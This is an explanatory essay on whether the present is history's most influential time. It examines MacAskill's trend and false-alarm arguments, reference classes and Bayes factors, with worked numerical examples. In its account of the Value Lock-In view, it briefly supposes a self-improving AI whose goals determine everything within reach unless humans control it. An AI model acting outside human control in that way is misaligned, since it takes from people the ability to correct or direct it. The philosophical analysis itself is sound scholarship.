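# Which past eras count? The reference class problem in inductive arguments against a pivotal present

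## The claim that the present is pivotal, and what a reference class is

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. The name comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". The idea has a following in effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The entry *Hinge of history* on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, lists the philosopher Toby Ord and the writer Holden Karnofsky among those who explicitly endorse it.

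A common reply is that earlier eras also looked pivotal to the people living in them. Another version is that influence over the future has kept rising and so probably hasn't peaked yet. Both versions compare the present with a set of past eras, and there is no agreed way to choose that set. This is a special case of the reference class problem, an old problem in probability theory.

### Parfit's claim and two pictures behind it

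Parfit first made the claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he wrote that the next few centuries "will be the most important in human history". In *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that the discoveries of the last two centuries have made the world change faster than ever before, and that humans will soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He added that if they act wisely for a few centuries, they will survive their "most dangerous and decisive period", and their descendants could then spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union he went further, saying that if no other intelligent beings exist in the observable universe, this may be the most critical part of the history of the universe.

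In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill collects these passages and notes that Parfit, in print, asserts the claim without arguing for it, while discussing other things. In the talk, Parfit does give one argument. He says the time before humans spread to other planets is the dangerous time, because a very large asteroid, among other dangers, could end a species that lives on only one. The argument is weak as it stands, since MacAskill puts the annual risk from an asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million. If the present is unusually dangerous, most of the danger has to come from things people make.

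In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) described a "time of perils" through which any technological civilisation might have to pass. A species discovers the laws of nature, acquires the power to destroy itself, and then either learns to limit its use of that power or perishes. He thought humans had reached this stage within the same few centuries in which they first became able to leave the planet. MacAskill borrows the phrase for what he calls the Time of Perils view and adds three conditions. The risk of extinction must not be higher still in some later century, or that century may matter more than this one. The risk must eventually fall, or humanity can't expect much of a future and preventing extinction today loses most of its enormous value. And people must be able to do something about the risk, or it makes no difference to what anyone should do.

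The other picture is what MacAskill calls the Value Lock-In view, which holds that people will soon invent a technology that lets whoever is alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. The usual candidate is artificial intelligence well beyond the human level, and MacAskill associates the view mainly with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their story, a machine improves its own intelligence, uses the gain to improve itself further, and may surpass the combined intelligence of humanity within days or weeks. From then on, its goals determine what happens to everything within reach, unless humans have managed to control it, in which case the values of those humans do. MacAskill's earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), also gives a more general version, which he credits to Carl Shulman, in which the pivotal moment comes when people learn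 to engineer the motivations of the next generation, by AI or perhaps by genetic engineering or very effective brainwashing.

The two pictures suggest different comparisons with the past. Someone worried about extinction will look for earlier eras in which humans could have wiped themselves out, and according to Sagan there were none. To someone worried about lock-in, the era when the world religions were founded looks much more like the present.

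### Influential and pivotal

"The most important time in history" could mean many things. MacAskill chooses a meaning that bears on whether people who care about the very long run should spend their money now or invest it so that they, or like-minded successors, can spend more later. At a real return of 5% a year, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Spending now makes sense only if today's opportunities are good enough to make up for that lost growth.

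So he defines the *influentialness* of a time as how much expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. ("Expected" good is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) In the 2019 post he put the same idea as a choice, where one time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources, for direct work only, to a long-term-minded altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second.

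MacAskill states the hypothesis in two strengths. The strong version is that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. "Among the very most" is vague, and he suggests reading it as "among the million most influential". The weaker version, Restricted-HH, compares us only with the people who will live over the coming 1,000 years, perhaps billions to hundreds of billions of them. He restricts it because if nobody today can pass resources to people a million years from now, their influence hardly matters for today's decisions. The strong version entails the weak one, but the weak one doesn't entail the strong one, since the most influential time might come in the year 50,000. He finds the weak version much more plausible at the outset, though he argues against it too.

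When we decide whether to spend or invest, what matters is how we compare with later people. How we compare with past people matters only as evidence about this, as the philosopher Andreas Mogensen stresses in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). One can reasonably ask how strong that evidence is.

Mogensen also objects that the strong version isn't quite what Parfit had in mind. It takes for granted that humanity will last long enough to fill the galaxy. Parfit thought the present decisive largely because survival is in doubt. On MacAskill's wording, somebody who knew the hypothesis to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, which is an odd result for a thesis that people mostly hold *because* they worry about extinction. The objection seems right. Mogensen's repair is to require only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical, which leaves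 room for a serious chance of an early end. (MacAskill half anticipates the problem. The claim he thinks Parfit would endorse is conditional: *if* civilisation survives the next few centuries, then we are among the most influential people ever.)

Influentialness, unlike being pivotal, depends on what people know. An era is *pivotal* if decisions made in it could settle much of the long-run future, whether or not anybody at the time could know it. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who has a chance to shape the entire future of the human race but has no way to find that out. The hunter-gatherer lives at a pivotal time but not an influential one, because he can't turn his resources into large amounts of expected good. The 2019 post gives a more realistic example. Hunter-gatherers could perhaps have sped up technology more than people can now, but they had no way of knowing that this would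 benefit the very long run. MacAskill adds that before the 17th century people did not even have the concept of expected value.

The gap between a danger and the knowledge of it can be much shorter than that. Sagan gives two examples. Physicists and engineers built nuclear weapons in 1945, but no one understood the global consequences of a nuclear war until 1983. Chemists invented CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s, but scientists didn't discover until 1974 that these gases attack the ozone layer. A government that made nuclear policy in 1955 was making possibly pivotal decisions without understanding what a nuclear war would do to the world.

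Mogensen noticed a problem with the definition. MacAskill wants us to calculate expected good with *our* probabilities, even for people who lived long ago. But by those probabilities the hunter-gatherer could have done a vast amount of good, so the definition seems to make him influential. Mogensen suggests imagining that the hunter-gatherer had tried to do as much good as possible. We use his beliefs to work out what he would have chosen, and our own to judge how good that choice was. His ignorance then lowers his influence, as MacAskill intended.

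An era can also *seem* pivotal to the people living in it without being pivotal. Historians can often document what people believed about their own times, but establishing that an era really was pivotal is far harder and may take thousands more years.

### Reference classes

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of a life insurer that wants to know the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within the next twelve months. Because no record of Alice's own life contains the answer, the insurer gathers past customers who resembled her, counts how many died within a year, and treats that share as her probability. The group of past cases is a *reference class*.

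Suppose that 1 in 100 past customers of Alice's age died within a year, and that 1 in 12 past customers with her heart condition did. Alice belongs to both groups, and the two rates would lead to very different premiums. The insurer could look only at people of her age who also had her condition, but it may have had only three such customers, all of whom lived, and three people are too few to base a premium on. If it counts only past customers who were like Alice in every respect, there will be none.

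This is the *reference class problem*. One case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and it is not obvious which frequency to use. Roth and Tolbert trace the problem to the logician John Venn in 1866 and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1949. By their definition, it arises when two classes overlap but neither contains the other, as with Alice's age group and her fellow heart patients, so one cannot simply use the narrower class. Philosophers have proposed various rules for choosing a class, but none is generally accepted.

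Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem is less serious for anyone who makes many predictions. If two statistical models give very different forecasts for a large number of patients, the outcomes for those patients can show that at least one model is wrong. A single prediction can't be checked this way, and the present era is a single case. It is also harder to assess than Alice's case, because the insurer knows which past customers died, but nobody has a list of the past eras that turned out to be pivotal.

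A dispute that Sagan describes shows why the choice of reference class matters. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned that we probably don't live at a special moment in the lifetime of our species. From the species' age alone, he derived that humans will last at least another 12 years and at most another 8 million, with 97.5% confidence in each bound. Sagan found this "vaporish". He replied that we know more about our moment than its date, and that it differs from every earlier one because humans can now destroy themselves and can now leave the Earth. Yet Sagan also calculated that someone dropped onto the Earth at a random point in its history would have less than 1 chance in 10 million of landing in these few centuries. He took this as a measure of how extraordinary the present is, whereas MacAskill takes small numbers of this general kind as a reason to doubt that it is extraordinary.

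Three classes of past eras are serious candidates for comparison with the present. The broadest includes all past generations, because ours is one generation among many. The second includes only eras whose people believed they were living at a pivotal time, because the present looks similar to us. The third includes only eras that faced a transformative technology, as the first agricultural societies did, regardless of what people thought of it at the time. The present plausibly belongs to all three. The class of all generations contains the other two, which overlap only partly, like Alice's age group and her fellow heart patients.

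### Prior, posterior and Bayes factor

A few terms from probability help us say how much the choice matters. The *prior* is the probability we give a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the *posterior* is the probability we give it afterwards. Easwaran (2011) sets out this standard usage in *Bayesianism II*. The *Bayes factor*, which measures the strength of the evidence, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

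Mogensen gives an example of a prior taken from a reference class. You are one of 20 guests at a party, and you learn that the host secretly admires 4 of them. Your prior that you are one of the four should be 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. To extend the example, suppose the host saves you a seat, which he does for 60% of the guests he admires and 15% of the others. The Bayes factor is 60/15, or 4, so your odds become even and your posterior is 50%. But suppose you are also one of five old school friends at the party, and you know that he admires three of those five. If you start from that class, your prior is 60%, and the saved seat raises it to about 86%, assuming it carries the same weight among school friends.

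(Readers who turn to MacAskill's chapter should know that a footnote there defines the Bayes factor differently, as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence. That is the posterior odds. His calculations in the text follow the usual meaning.)

In the party example the class affects only the prior, but with past eras it can also affect the Bayes factor. The share of past eras that were pivotal might supply a prior for the present. The share of non-pivotal eras that nevertheless seemed pivotal to informed people living in them, the *false-alarm rate*, helps determine the Bayes factor, because it measures how often the evidence we have appears when the claim is false.

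## Two arguments from the past: rising influence and earlier false alarms

People who appeal to history against the hinge hypothesis often switch between two arguments without distinguishing them. The *trend argument* is that influentialness has kept rising and will continue to. The *false-alarm argument* is that earlier eras also seemed pivotal but were not.

Someone who makes the trend argument accepts that we are more influential than anyone before us, but expects influence to keep rising. Those who make the false-alarm argument think our impression of our own time is unreliable, which leaves us close to whatever low prior we started from. Their argument doesn't depend on whether influence has risen.

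The two arguments are also in some tension. The trend argument relies on people today knowing far more than people did in 1600. But if people in 1600 misjudged their own era because they knew so little, their mistakes are a poor guide to whether we are misjudging ours. Anyone who uses both arguments therefore has to defend the claim, which is not absurd, that humanity has learned a great deal about how to do good but very little about how to tell whether its own time is special.

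### MacAskill's trend argument

MacAskill calls his version the inductive argument and thinks it counts against the hypothesis whatever prior one starts from. Its first premise is that comparable people have become more influential over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. The second is that this growth in knowledge and opportunities will continue. He concludes that the people to whom we can pass resources will be more influential than we are, which gives altruists a reason to invest now and leave the spending to their successors.

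MacAskill's main example is a well-educated European living in 1600. He thinks we should clearly want this person to pass his money on to us rather than spend it directly on doing good. The European had few ways to affect the long-run future, since nobody then knew of the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes, or could have done anything about it. He also had a poor grasp of how the world works, and probably believed that witches could summon storms and that mice formed spontaneously in piles of straw. MacAskill puts most weight on morality. Educated Europeans of the time regarded slavery as natural and torture as normal, and thought that women and people of other religions mattered less than Christian men. A sincere altruist with those beliefs might have spent his fortune persecuting heretics.

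MacAskill admits that the comparison with 1920 and 1970 is less clear-cut, because people could by then have known about some of the risks from new technology. His example, that Alan Turing and I. J. Good had identified possible risks from artificial intelligence, applies to 1970 but not to 1920, when Turing was a child. He still thinks we are much better placed than people were then. Decades ago, people could do little about dangerous AI or synthetic biology. Nobody yet understood the global effects of a nuclear war, and scientists reached a consensus on human-caused climate change only between the 1970s and the 1990s. Population ethics, which asks how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill doubts that, without this field, anyone would have reliably prioritized preventing extinction over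 other good causes.

He lists things that people don't yet know but might find out. They don't know how large a disaster would kill everyone, or how likely civilisation would be to recover from a smaller one. They can't forecast well beyond a few years, and they have no good theory of how to weigh a tiny probability of enormous value. The answers could change what altruists should do first, much as population ethics did.

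MacAskill uses a simple model to connect better knowledge with greater influence. Suppose the right use of a sum of money is worth 1 and the wrong use is worth 0. If you would choose rightly with probability 0.6 and your successor with probability 0.8, it is better to hand the money over, even if doing so loses as much as 0.2 in value. But this assumes that your successor's opportunities are as good as yours. If they are only half as good, your successor's expected value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is less than your 0.6, so it is better to spend the money yourself. Growing knowledge therefore supports the conclusion that influence is rising only if opportunities don't shrink faster than judgement improves. Few people doubt that knowledge has grown, and most serious objections concern the opportunities.

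As a check, MacAskill sets the long run aside and asks how much good people in each era could do for their own contemporaries. He thinks this has risen because medicine and the study of poverty have improved so much, even though the world is richer and has already solved many of its easier problems. The eradication of smallpox is an apparent counterexample, since it was extraordinarily cost-effective in the 1970s. MacAskill replies that altruists at the time couldn't have identified it in advance as such a good opportunity. Whether one accepts this reply depends on how much foresight one thinks they had, an issue that recurs in the objections.

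### Who counts as a comparable person

The phrase "comparable people" in the first premise already involves a choice of class. MacAskill assigns influentialness to a person at a particular time, because it can differ enormously between people alive at the same time. A rural farmer in the Central African Republic today can't use most of the opportunities open to a rich philanthropist. So to compare influentialness from 1600 to the present, one must first pick a type of person in each era, and MacAskill picks the well-educated European.

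In the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post, the researcher Carl Shulman proposed a different counterpart for the longtermists it addressed, who think that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most. Shulman pointed out that few people are longtermists today, just as few people around 1600 supported the experimental science promoted by Francis Bacon. On this view, a present-day longtermist should compare herself with an early enthusiast for the new science, whose unusual beliefs turned out to be very useful. Such a person could have helped science and the institutions of the Enlightenment grow when they were still tiny. MacAskill replied that nobody in 1600 could have known that this was a good way to influence the very long run.

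Shulman also had the more general worry that the answer depends on what we assume past altruists knew. There were no longtermist altruists in 1600, so to ask what they could have achieved, we have to imagine some. One with only the beliefs of an average scholar would waste the money, but one who also had the modern idea that the future could be vast and that institutions shape it may do very well. MacAskill accepted that the comparison is tricky to set up. He added that imagining a longtermist in the past makes his own argument harder to make, since we would be even less inclined to entrust the money to someone in 1600 who didn't care about the long run.

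Influence may not have risen at all for people in a position to found or reform a religion. In a footnote, MacAskill allows that people in 1600 may have had one unusually good opportunity, which was to shape the values of their time. Values can persist for very long periods, for example through religious institutions. It isn't obvious that anyone in the last hundred years had more power to shape the beliefs of later centuries than Muhammad or Martin Luther did. MacAskill would answer that they didn't know which values to spread, and so did little *expected* good. That may be right, but then the case for rising influence among such people rests entirely on the claim that we know better which values to spread.

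### Objections to the evidence for a trend

Mogensen, whose reply to MacAskill appeared in the journal *Analysis*, objects that nearly all the evidence compares the present with some earlier time, and hardly any compares earlier times with one another. Suppose we could measure influentialness in 1600, 1920, 1970 and today. The values might be 1, 2, 4 and 8, or 1, 1, 1 and 8. Both series fit everything MacAskill says about those years, since in both we are more influential than people were then. But the first is a steady trend, while the second is flat with a spike at the end, which is roughly what someone who believes in the hinge hypothesis would expect.

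Mogensen adds that we should start with a low prior for the claim that we stand out from everyone before us. The reasoning is the same as in MacAskill's argument elsewhere that we probably don't stand out from everyone who will ever live.

MacAskill has a partial answer, because he points to a cause, the growth of knowledge, as well as the past pattern. People knew more in 1920 than in 1600, and more in 1970 than in 1920, so by his account influence should have risen at the intermediate steps too. This works for knowledge but less well for opportunities, which may have jumped. Before 1945 humans had almost no means of destroying themselves, so altruists had almost no chance to prevent it. If that jump accounts for much of our influence, the series looks more like a spike than a steady rise.

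*Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a commentary on the chapter, suggests that the apparent moral progress in the trend may be moral fashion. Societies closer to us in time tend to think more like us, so they seem to us to have better values. If this is right, people in every era would see a moral trend rising towards themselves. A theologian of 1600, for example, could have placed pagan antiquity at the bottom of such a trend and his own church near the top.

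MacAskill discussed a version of this in 2019. Victorian altruists might have been very bad at improving the long-run future by their own standards, but might still have preferred to try rather than leave their money to people with quite different aims. He thinks people who believe in objective moral truths, or in something close to them, should be more willing to hand over the money, and he leans that way himself. But the chapter describes moral progress as the most important of our three advantages over 1600, so a reader who doubts moral progress would have to reject much of the argument, though not the part about science.

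### Spending, investing and the case of 1960

Mogensen asks how we could be more influential than earlier people when whatever we manage to do is partly a result of what they did. We could be, because the definition of influentialness counts only direct spending. If a merchant in 1600 had helped to found a college, and its graduates had done enormous good four centuries later, MacAskill could call this a return on investment and leave it out of the merchant's influentialness.

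MacAskill leaves investment out of the definition because, if money reliably grows, earlier people can always do more than later people by letting it grow and passing it on. But the definition then needs a clear line between spending and investing, and Mogensen argues that there isn't one. MacAskill counts time spent on increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, but treats the chance to shape the values of one's age as an opportunity for direct spending. So persuading people to become altruists is investment, while persuading them to abolish judicial torture seems to be direct spending. It is also unclear how to classify *money* spent on recruiting altruists, or time spent on making existing altruists more powerful.

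Defining an investment as any use of resources that aims at a distant payoff would not fix this. As Mogensen points out, longtermists aim at distant payoffs all the time, so everything they do would count as investment. They would have no direct spending to compare across the centuries, and the question of whether to spend or invest would disappear.

He has a second objection, which would stand even if someone drew the line cleanly. A person deciding whether to spend or invest needs to know which does more good now. She can't learn this from a rising trend in the value of spending, because the value of investing may have risen just as fast. Suppose a unit of direct spending could do 1 unit of good in 1600, 5 in 1970 and 10 today, and the same was true of a unit of investment. Influentialness would have risen tenfold, but the two options would have been equally good in every period. The record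 would then give us no reason to expect that investing does more good than spending today. This is Mogensen's most damaging point, because MacAskill chose his definition to help with that decision.

Shulman's objection starts from the same decision, which for a donor depends on the effect of one extra unit of resources. Extra units do less when many people are already working on a problem. Founding a field such as population ethics achieves far more per person than enlarging it by 1% later. So he thought it quite plausible that about 1960 was a much better time than the present for an altruist to reduce the risk of extinction, because the relevant fields were almost empty. He also disputed MacAskill's claim in the post that an altruist a few decades ago would not have thought of the risks from AI or engineered diseases. Pioneers of computing had discussed the risks from AI, and scientists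 who worried about nuclear war often worried about germ warfare too.

MacAskill conceded that his claim was too strong and probably wrong. But he wasn't sure he would have picked AI if he had lived in the 1950s. He mentioned the Foresight Institute, a group of idealistic futurists who focused on nanotechnology in the late 1980s, as a possible example of people who looked ahead and chose something less important. He also agreed that founding a field is better than joining one, and expected there would be more fields to found.

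If Shulman is right about 1960, influentialness rose for centuries and then fell within living memory. The first premise would then fail for the most recent period, which matters most for a forecast. His case is plausible but unproven. It requires that an altruist in 1960 could have foreseen which problem to work on and done something useful about it.

### Why a rising line does not show where the peak is

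Even if all these objections fail and influentialness has risen steadily up to now, people living before the peak and people living at it would both look back on such a rise. The rise so far is therefore about as likely if the peak is now as if it comes in 500 years, so the Bayes factor between those two possibilities is close to 1. The argument then depends on its second premise, which is a claim about what will cause influence to grow in future.

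MacAskill himself expects the growth to end. He considers the worry that his reasoning would lead people to save forever. He replies that the pace at which we improve our understanding will inevitably slow, and may have been slowing for the last fifty years. He adds that each generation that waits has less future left to affect, so at some point waiting will do more harm than good. This reply is sensible, but it leaves open when that point comes, and the comparison with 1600 can't settle that.

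Economic growth shows how badly an extrapolation can go wrong. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. MacAskill calculates that if it grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce about 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth therefore has to slow, which makes the present unusual. He calls this the strongest reason to think that we live at an unusually influential time, because the faster people work through possible inventions, the more likely they are to find a decisive one. He adds that this argument doesn't single out this century from others in the next few thousand years.

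Shulman gives a reason to expect influence to fall once technology allows somebody to lock in the future or end it. Every later year carries some chance that this happens, and afterwards there is little left to influence. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 each year, the probability that the future was still open after 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. Larger populations also make any one person's resources a smaller share of the total. MacAskill replied that these factors can't outweigh complete ignorance. If people remain unable to steer the long run until they have computers the size of solar systems, the most influential time will come then, however many people are alive.

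C. S. Lewis imagined a curve of this kind in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which MacAskill quotes in the 2019 post. Lewis thought that human power over the future would peak in one dominant age, rather than grow with each generation. That age would resist its predecessors most successfully and control its successors most completely. For the sake of argument, he placed it in the hundredth century AD. People living just before it would have had a strong inductive argument that the peak was still far away.

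### The false-alarm argument

The popular form of the false-alarm argument is that people have always thought they lived at a turning point and have always been wrong. Both claims are doubtful. Many people may have expected their children's lives to be much like their own. And we can't know that everyone who did expect a turning point was wrong unless we know that no past era was pivotal. The historical record is also one-sided, because an era that ended in human extinction would have left no one to describe it.

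A more careful version of the argument depends on how often false alarms occur, so it doesn't need the word "always". A smoke alarm is much better evidence of a fire if it has gone off once in ten years than if it goes off every week. In the 2019 post, MacAskill tried to estimate the false-alarm rate for eras. He assumed that people at the real hinge of history would certainly have apparent evidence of it, and guessed that people at other times would have such evidence about 1% of the time. He thought this guess was generous to the hypothesis, because it amounts to only one misleading century in the last 10,000 years.

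To show that it was generous, he listed periods that might have looked like the hinge to people living in them. Several were religious: the lifetimes of leaders such as Moses, the Buddha and Muhammad, the beginnings of Christianity, and the Reformation. The others were the colonial era, the early industrial revolution, and the two world wars, which ended with fascism defeated. He added that there must be countless other events that seemed momentous at the time but that people have since forgotten.

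MacAskill says that these periods might have seemed like good evidence to observers "had they thought about it". So his list includes eras in which a thoughtful person *could* have concluded that the time was pivotal, whether or not anyone did. A list of eras in which people actually announced a turning point would be different.

It is also unclear whether the earlier alarms were false. Billions of people still live by the teachings of Jesus, Muhammad or the Buddha, and the industrial revolution changed how almost everyone lives. People who thought at the time that these events would shape the distant future may have been right. MacAskill could reply that his hypothesis is about the most influential time ever, and that none of these events marked it. But an era can be pivotal without being the most influential, so anyone asking whether the present is pivotal should hesitate to count the founding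 of Islam as a false alarm.

In the later chapter, MacAskill drops both the list and the 1% estimate but keeps the general doubt. He writes that we lack a good track record of judging the importance of historical events and have some record of being badly wrong. He illustrates this with Li Si, a Chinese statesman of the third century BC who told his ruler that the chance to unify the world was the one moment in 10,000 ages. MacAskill treats this as an example of salience, the tendency to overrate what is happening in front of us. He also suspects that people who want the world to take extinction more seriously are biased towards arguments that the danger is great.

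The chapter's main point is that the hinge hypothesis is "fishy". If someone deals you a pack of cards in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled it, because that would explain the order much better than luck would. Similarly, MacAskill says that if you conclude you are among the most influential people ever, you should suspect your reasoning. This version of the argument doesn't depend on a debatable list of eras. But to apply it, we still have to know how often poor reasoning leads people to this conclusion. That is close to the question the 1% was meant to answer, and the chapter gives no number for it.

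### What MacAskill has said since

MacAskill has changed his mind about much of this. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, he contrasts two ways of reasoning. On the "outside view", we could be living at any time, so we are very unlikely to live at a crucial one and should expect broad trends to continue. On the "inside view", we try to understand the mechanisms at work and accept what they imply, even if that is a break in the trend. His earlier scepticism came from the outside view. He says he has since been checking informally which approach predicts better, and that the inside view has repeatedly done better. His examples are the spread of the coronavirus in early 2020, the date of the vaccine, the growth of solar power, and progress in AI.

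He now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by very rapid technological change. He also argues that the next five or ten years "really are a special time", because AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy into a large one. This can happen only once, so investment in AI can't keep rising so fast. He acknowledges that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, mostly don't share his views.

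This is itself an argument from a reference class, in which the cases are predictions by people who reasoned from mechanisms and the frequency is how often they were right. MacAskill says he kept no formal record, so he may have remembered the successes better than the failures. The cases are also quite unlike the one at issue. Correctly extrapolating infections or the price of solar panels shows that someone can follow a fast trend for a few years, but not that they can tell which decade will still matter in a million years, which is the kind of judgement questioned in the chapter.

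His written work from the same year is more guarded. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he says he isn't confident that lock-in events will occur, but he expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. A one-in-three chance that everything is settled this century would give the same figure. In a summary of the paper, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he describes several lock-in mechanisms as fairly likely to arrive within our lifetimes, including AI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power.

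A third is a remarkable share for one century, since a later century could settle more only by settling over half of what remained. But the figure measures how pivotal the century is, not how much good an extra unit of money can do in it. So MacAskill can hold this view without accepting the hypothesis he rejected in the chapter, though he has plainly moved a long way towards it. In 2019 he put the probability that we live at the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, and called the range made-up and unstable.

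Part of the trend argument survives in MacAskill's recent work. In the 2025 interview he discusses whether people could leave most of the problems of rapid AI progress to a later, well-behaved superintelligence. This is the old advice to leave problems to better-informed successors, except that the wait is years instead of centuries. He thinks the advice is right for many of the problems but not all. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends steps to take now, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argues that locking in today's best guesses about a good future would risk making our errors permanent. He still believes that later people will understand morality better, but he now sees this as a reason to keep them free to change course, rather than to save money for them as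 he argued in 2020.

### Which argument depends more on the class

The trend argument holds for most choices of reference class. If we replace the European of 1600 with an Ottoman astronomer or a Chinese official, or go back to 1300, an educated altruist today still knows far more. The exception is the class of people who could shape the values of their age, for whom the direction of the trend is in doubt. For the other classes, the argument's main weakness is that the rise may stop at any time, and a better selection of past eras wouldn't fix that.

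The false-alarm argument depends more than the rising-influence argument on which past eras we include, because it is little more than a count of past cases. If we count every past generation, most of them may have raised no alarm, so an alarm today looks like fairly strong evidence that the present is pivotal. If we count only eras when people believed their own time was pivotal, every case includes an alarm by definition, and we can't tell how often ordinary times pass without one. If we count only eras that faced a transformative technology, we have a handful of cases, and in some of them the alarm may have been justified.

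## How a list of past eras is turned into a probability

To get from a list of past eras to a probability for the present, we need three counts. Take a class of *n* eras. In *k* of them the time seemed pivotal to informed people living in it, and in *t* of those *k* it really was. Assume for the moment that no other era in the class was pivotal. Then n − t eras were ordinary, and k − t of these raised an alarm anyway, so:

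false-alarm rate = (k − t) / (n − t)

The Bayes factor is the chance of an alarm in a pivotal era divided by the chance of one in an ordinary era. If people in a pivotal era would certainly notice, the first chance is 1, and the factor is 1 divided by the false-alarm rate:

posterior odds = prior odds × (n − t) / (k − t)

People in a pivotal era may well fail to notice it, though. If people raise an alarm in only half of such eras, the Bayes factor is half as large. A list with t = 0 can't be used to estimate that fraction, because it contains no pivotal eras.

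The formula also gives every alarm the same weight, so a preacher's warning about a comet counts as much as a physicist's warning about the hydrogen bomb. Someone who thinks today's evidence is better than the evidence behind most earlier alarms can count only alarms with comparable evidence. That lowers k and raises the Bayes factor, but deciding which evidence is comparable is again a choice of reference class.

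### MacAskill's figures

In 2019, MacAskill guessed that there had been one misleading century in the last 10,000 years. That gives n = 100, k = 1 and t = 0, so the false-alarm rate is 0.01 and the Bayes factor is 100. His prior was 1 in 100,000, or odds of 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of 100 to 99,999, a posterior of about 1 in 1,000. For a posterior of 1 in 10, he would have needed a Bayes factor of about 11,000.

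The periods MacAskill listed as possible false alarms fill more than one century. The entry for religious leaders alone includes Moses, the Buddha and Muhammad, who lived many centuries apart. If the list comes to about ten centuries, the factor falls to 10 and the posterior to about 1 in 10,000. MacAskill could assume a low false-alarm rate and still get a low posterior because his prior was so low.

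In the later chapter, MacAskill compares the arguments for the hinge with a randomised trial that only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. Such a trial has a Bayes factor of about 3, while one convention calls a factor of 100 "decisive". He finds it hard to see why informal arguments about AI or extinction should be much stronger evidence than the trial. But a factor of 3 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of one in three, which would mean that a third of all ordinary centuries produced evidence as good as ours. Even his own list falls well short of that. The 1% estimate gives a factor of 100, which is "decisive" by that convention and a lot for informal arguments. The two factors differ more than thirtyfold, and only a count of actual alarms could narrow the gap.

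### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that people raised an alarm in 10 of the last 100 centuries and that every alarm was false. The false-alarm rate is then 10/100 and the Bayes factor is 10.

We also need a prior, and one way to get it from the same list is Laplace's rule of succession. The rule estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds by adding one to the number of past successes and two to the number of past trials, then dividing the first sum by the second. The estimate is therefore above zero even after a hundred failures. With no pivotal century in 100, the prior for the present century is 1/102, or odds of 1 to 101. Multiplying these odds by 10 gives 10 to 101, a posterior of about 9%.

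Suppose someone objects that the 90 quiet centuries are irrelevant and counts only the 10 with an alarm. The rule of succession then gives a prior of 1/12, or about 8%. Because every century in this class had an alarm, the Bayes factor is 1, and an alarm today leaves the posterior at 8%.

A sceptic might instead add 900 prehistoric centuries, assuming that nobody in them raised an alarm. The prior drops to 1/1,002. But 10 alarms in 1,000 centuries is a false-alarm rate of only 1%, so the Bayes factor rises to 100. The posterior is again about 9%.

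| Class | Alarms | Bayes factor | Prior from the rule of succession | Posterior | Posterior from a fixed prior of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 alarmed centuries | 10 | 1 | 1 in 12 | 8.3% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 centuries | 10 | 10 | 1 in 102 | 9.0% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 centuries | 10 | 100 | 1 in 1,002 | 9.1% | about 1 in 1,000 |

The posterior hardly moves because n nearly cancels out. With t = 0, the prior odds are 1/(n + 1) and the Bayes factor is n/k, so the posterior odds are n/(k(n + 1)), which is very close to 1/k unless n is small. Adding quiet centuries lowers the estimated rates of pivotal centuries and false alarms by almost the same proportion.

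In the last column, by contrast, the prior comes from somewhere else and doesn't change with the class, so enlarging the class from 100 to 1,000 centuries raises the posterior tenfold. Adding quiet eras therefore helps the sceptic only if doing so lowers the prior. Otherwise it helps the believer, because an alarm is stronger evidence if people have rarely raised one.

Mixing reference classes is an easy mistake to make. Someone might argue that none of the last 1,000 centuries was pivotal, which gives a prior of 0.1%, and then that people who thought they lived in special times have always been mistaken, so today's alarm is not evidence of a pivotal present. The first argument uses the class of all centuries, while the second uses only the alarmed ones. Combining them leaves the posterior at 0.1%, more than eighty times lower than the answer from using either class consistently.

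Finding more alarms does help the sceptic. If historians discovered that people had raised now-forgotten alarms in 10 of the 90 centuries counted as quiet, k would be 20, the Bayes factor would fall to 5 and the posterior to about 5%. This is a real possibility for prehistory, when people may have raised alarms but had no writing to record them.

The length of an era matters less than one might expect. Suppose we divide the 100 centuries into 1,000 decades, and that each alarm lasted for its whole century. Then 100 decades have alarms, so the Bayes factor is still 10. The prior is 1/1,002 and the posterior is about 1%. This is consistent with the earlier 9% because it is the probability that this *decade* is pivotal, and a century contains ten decades.

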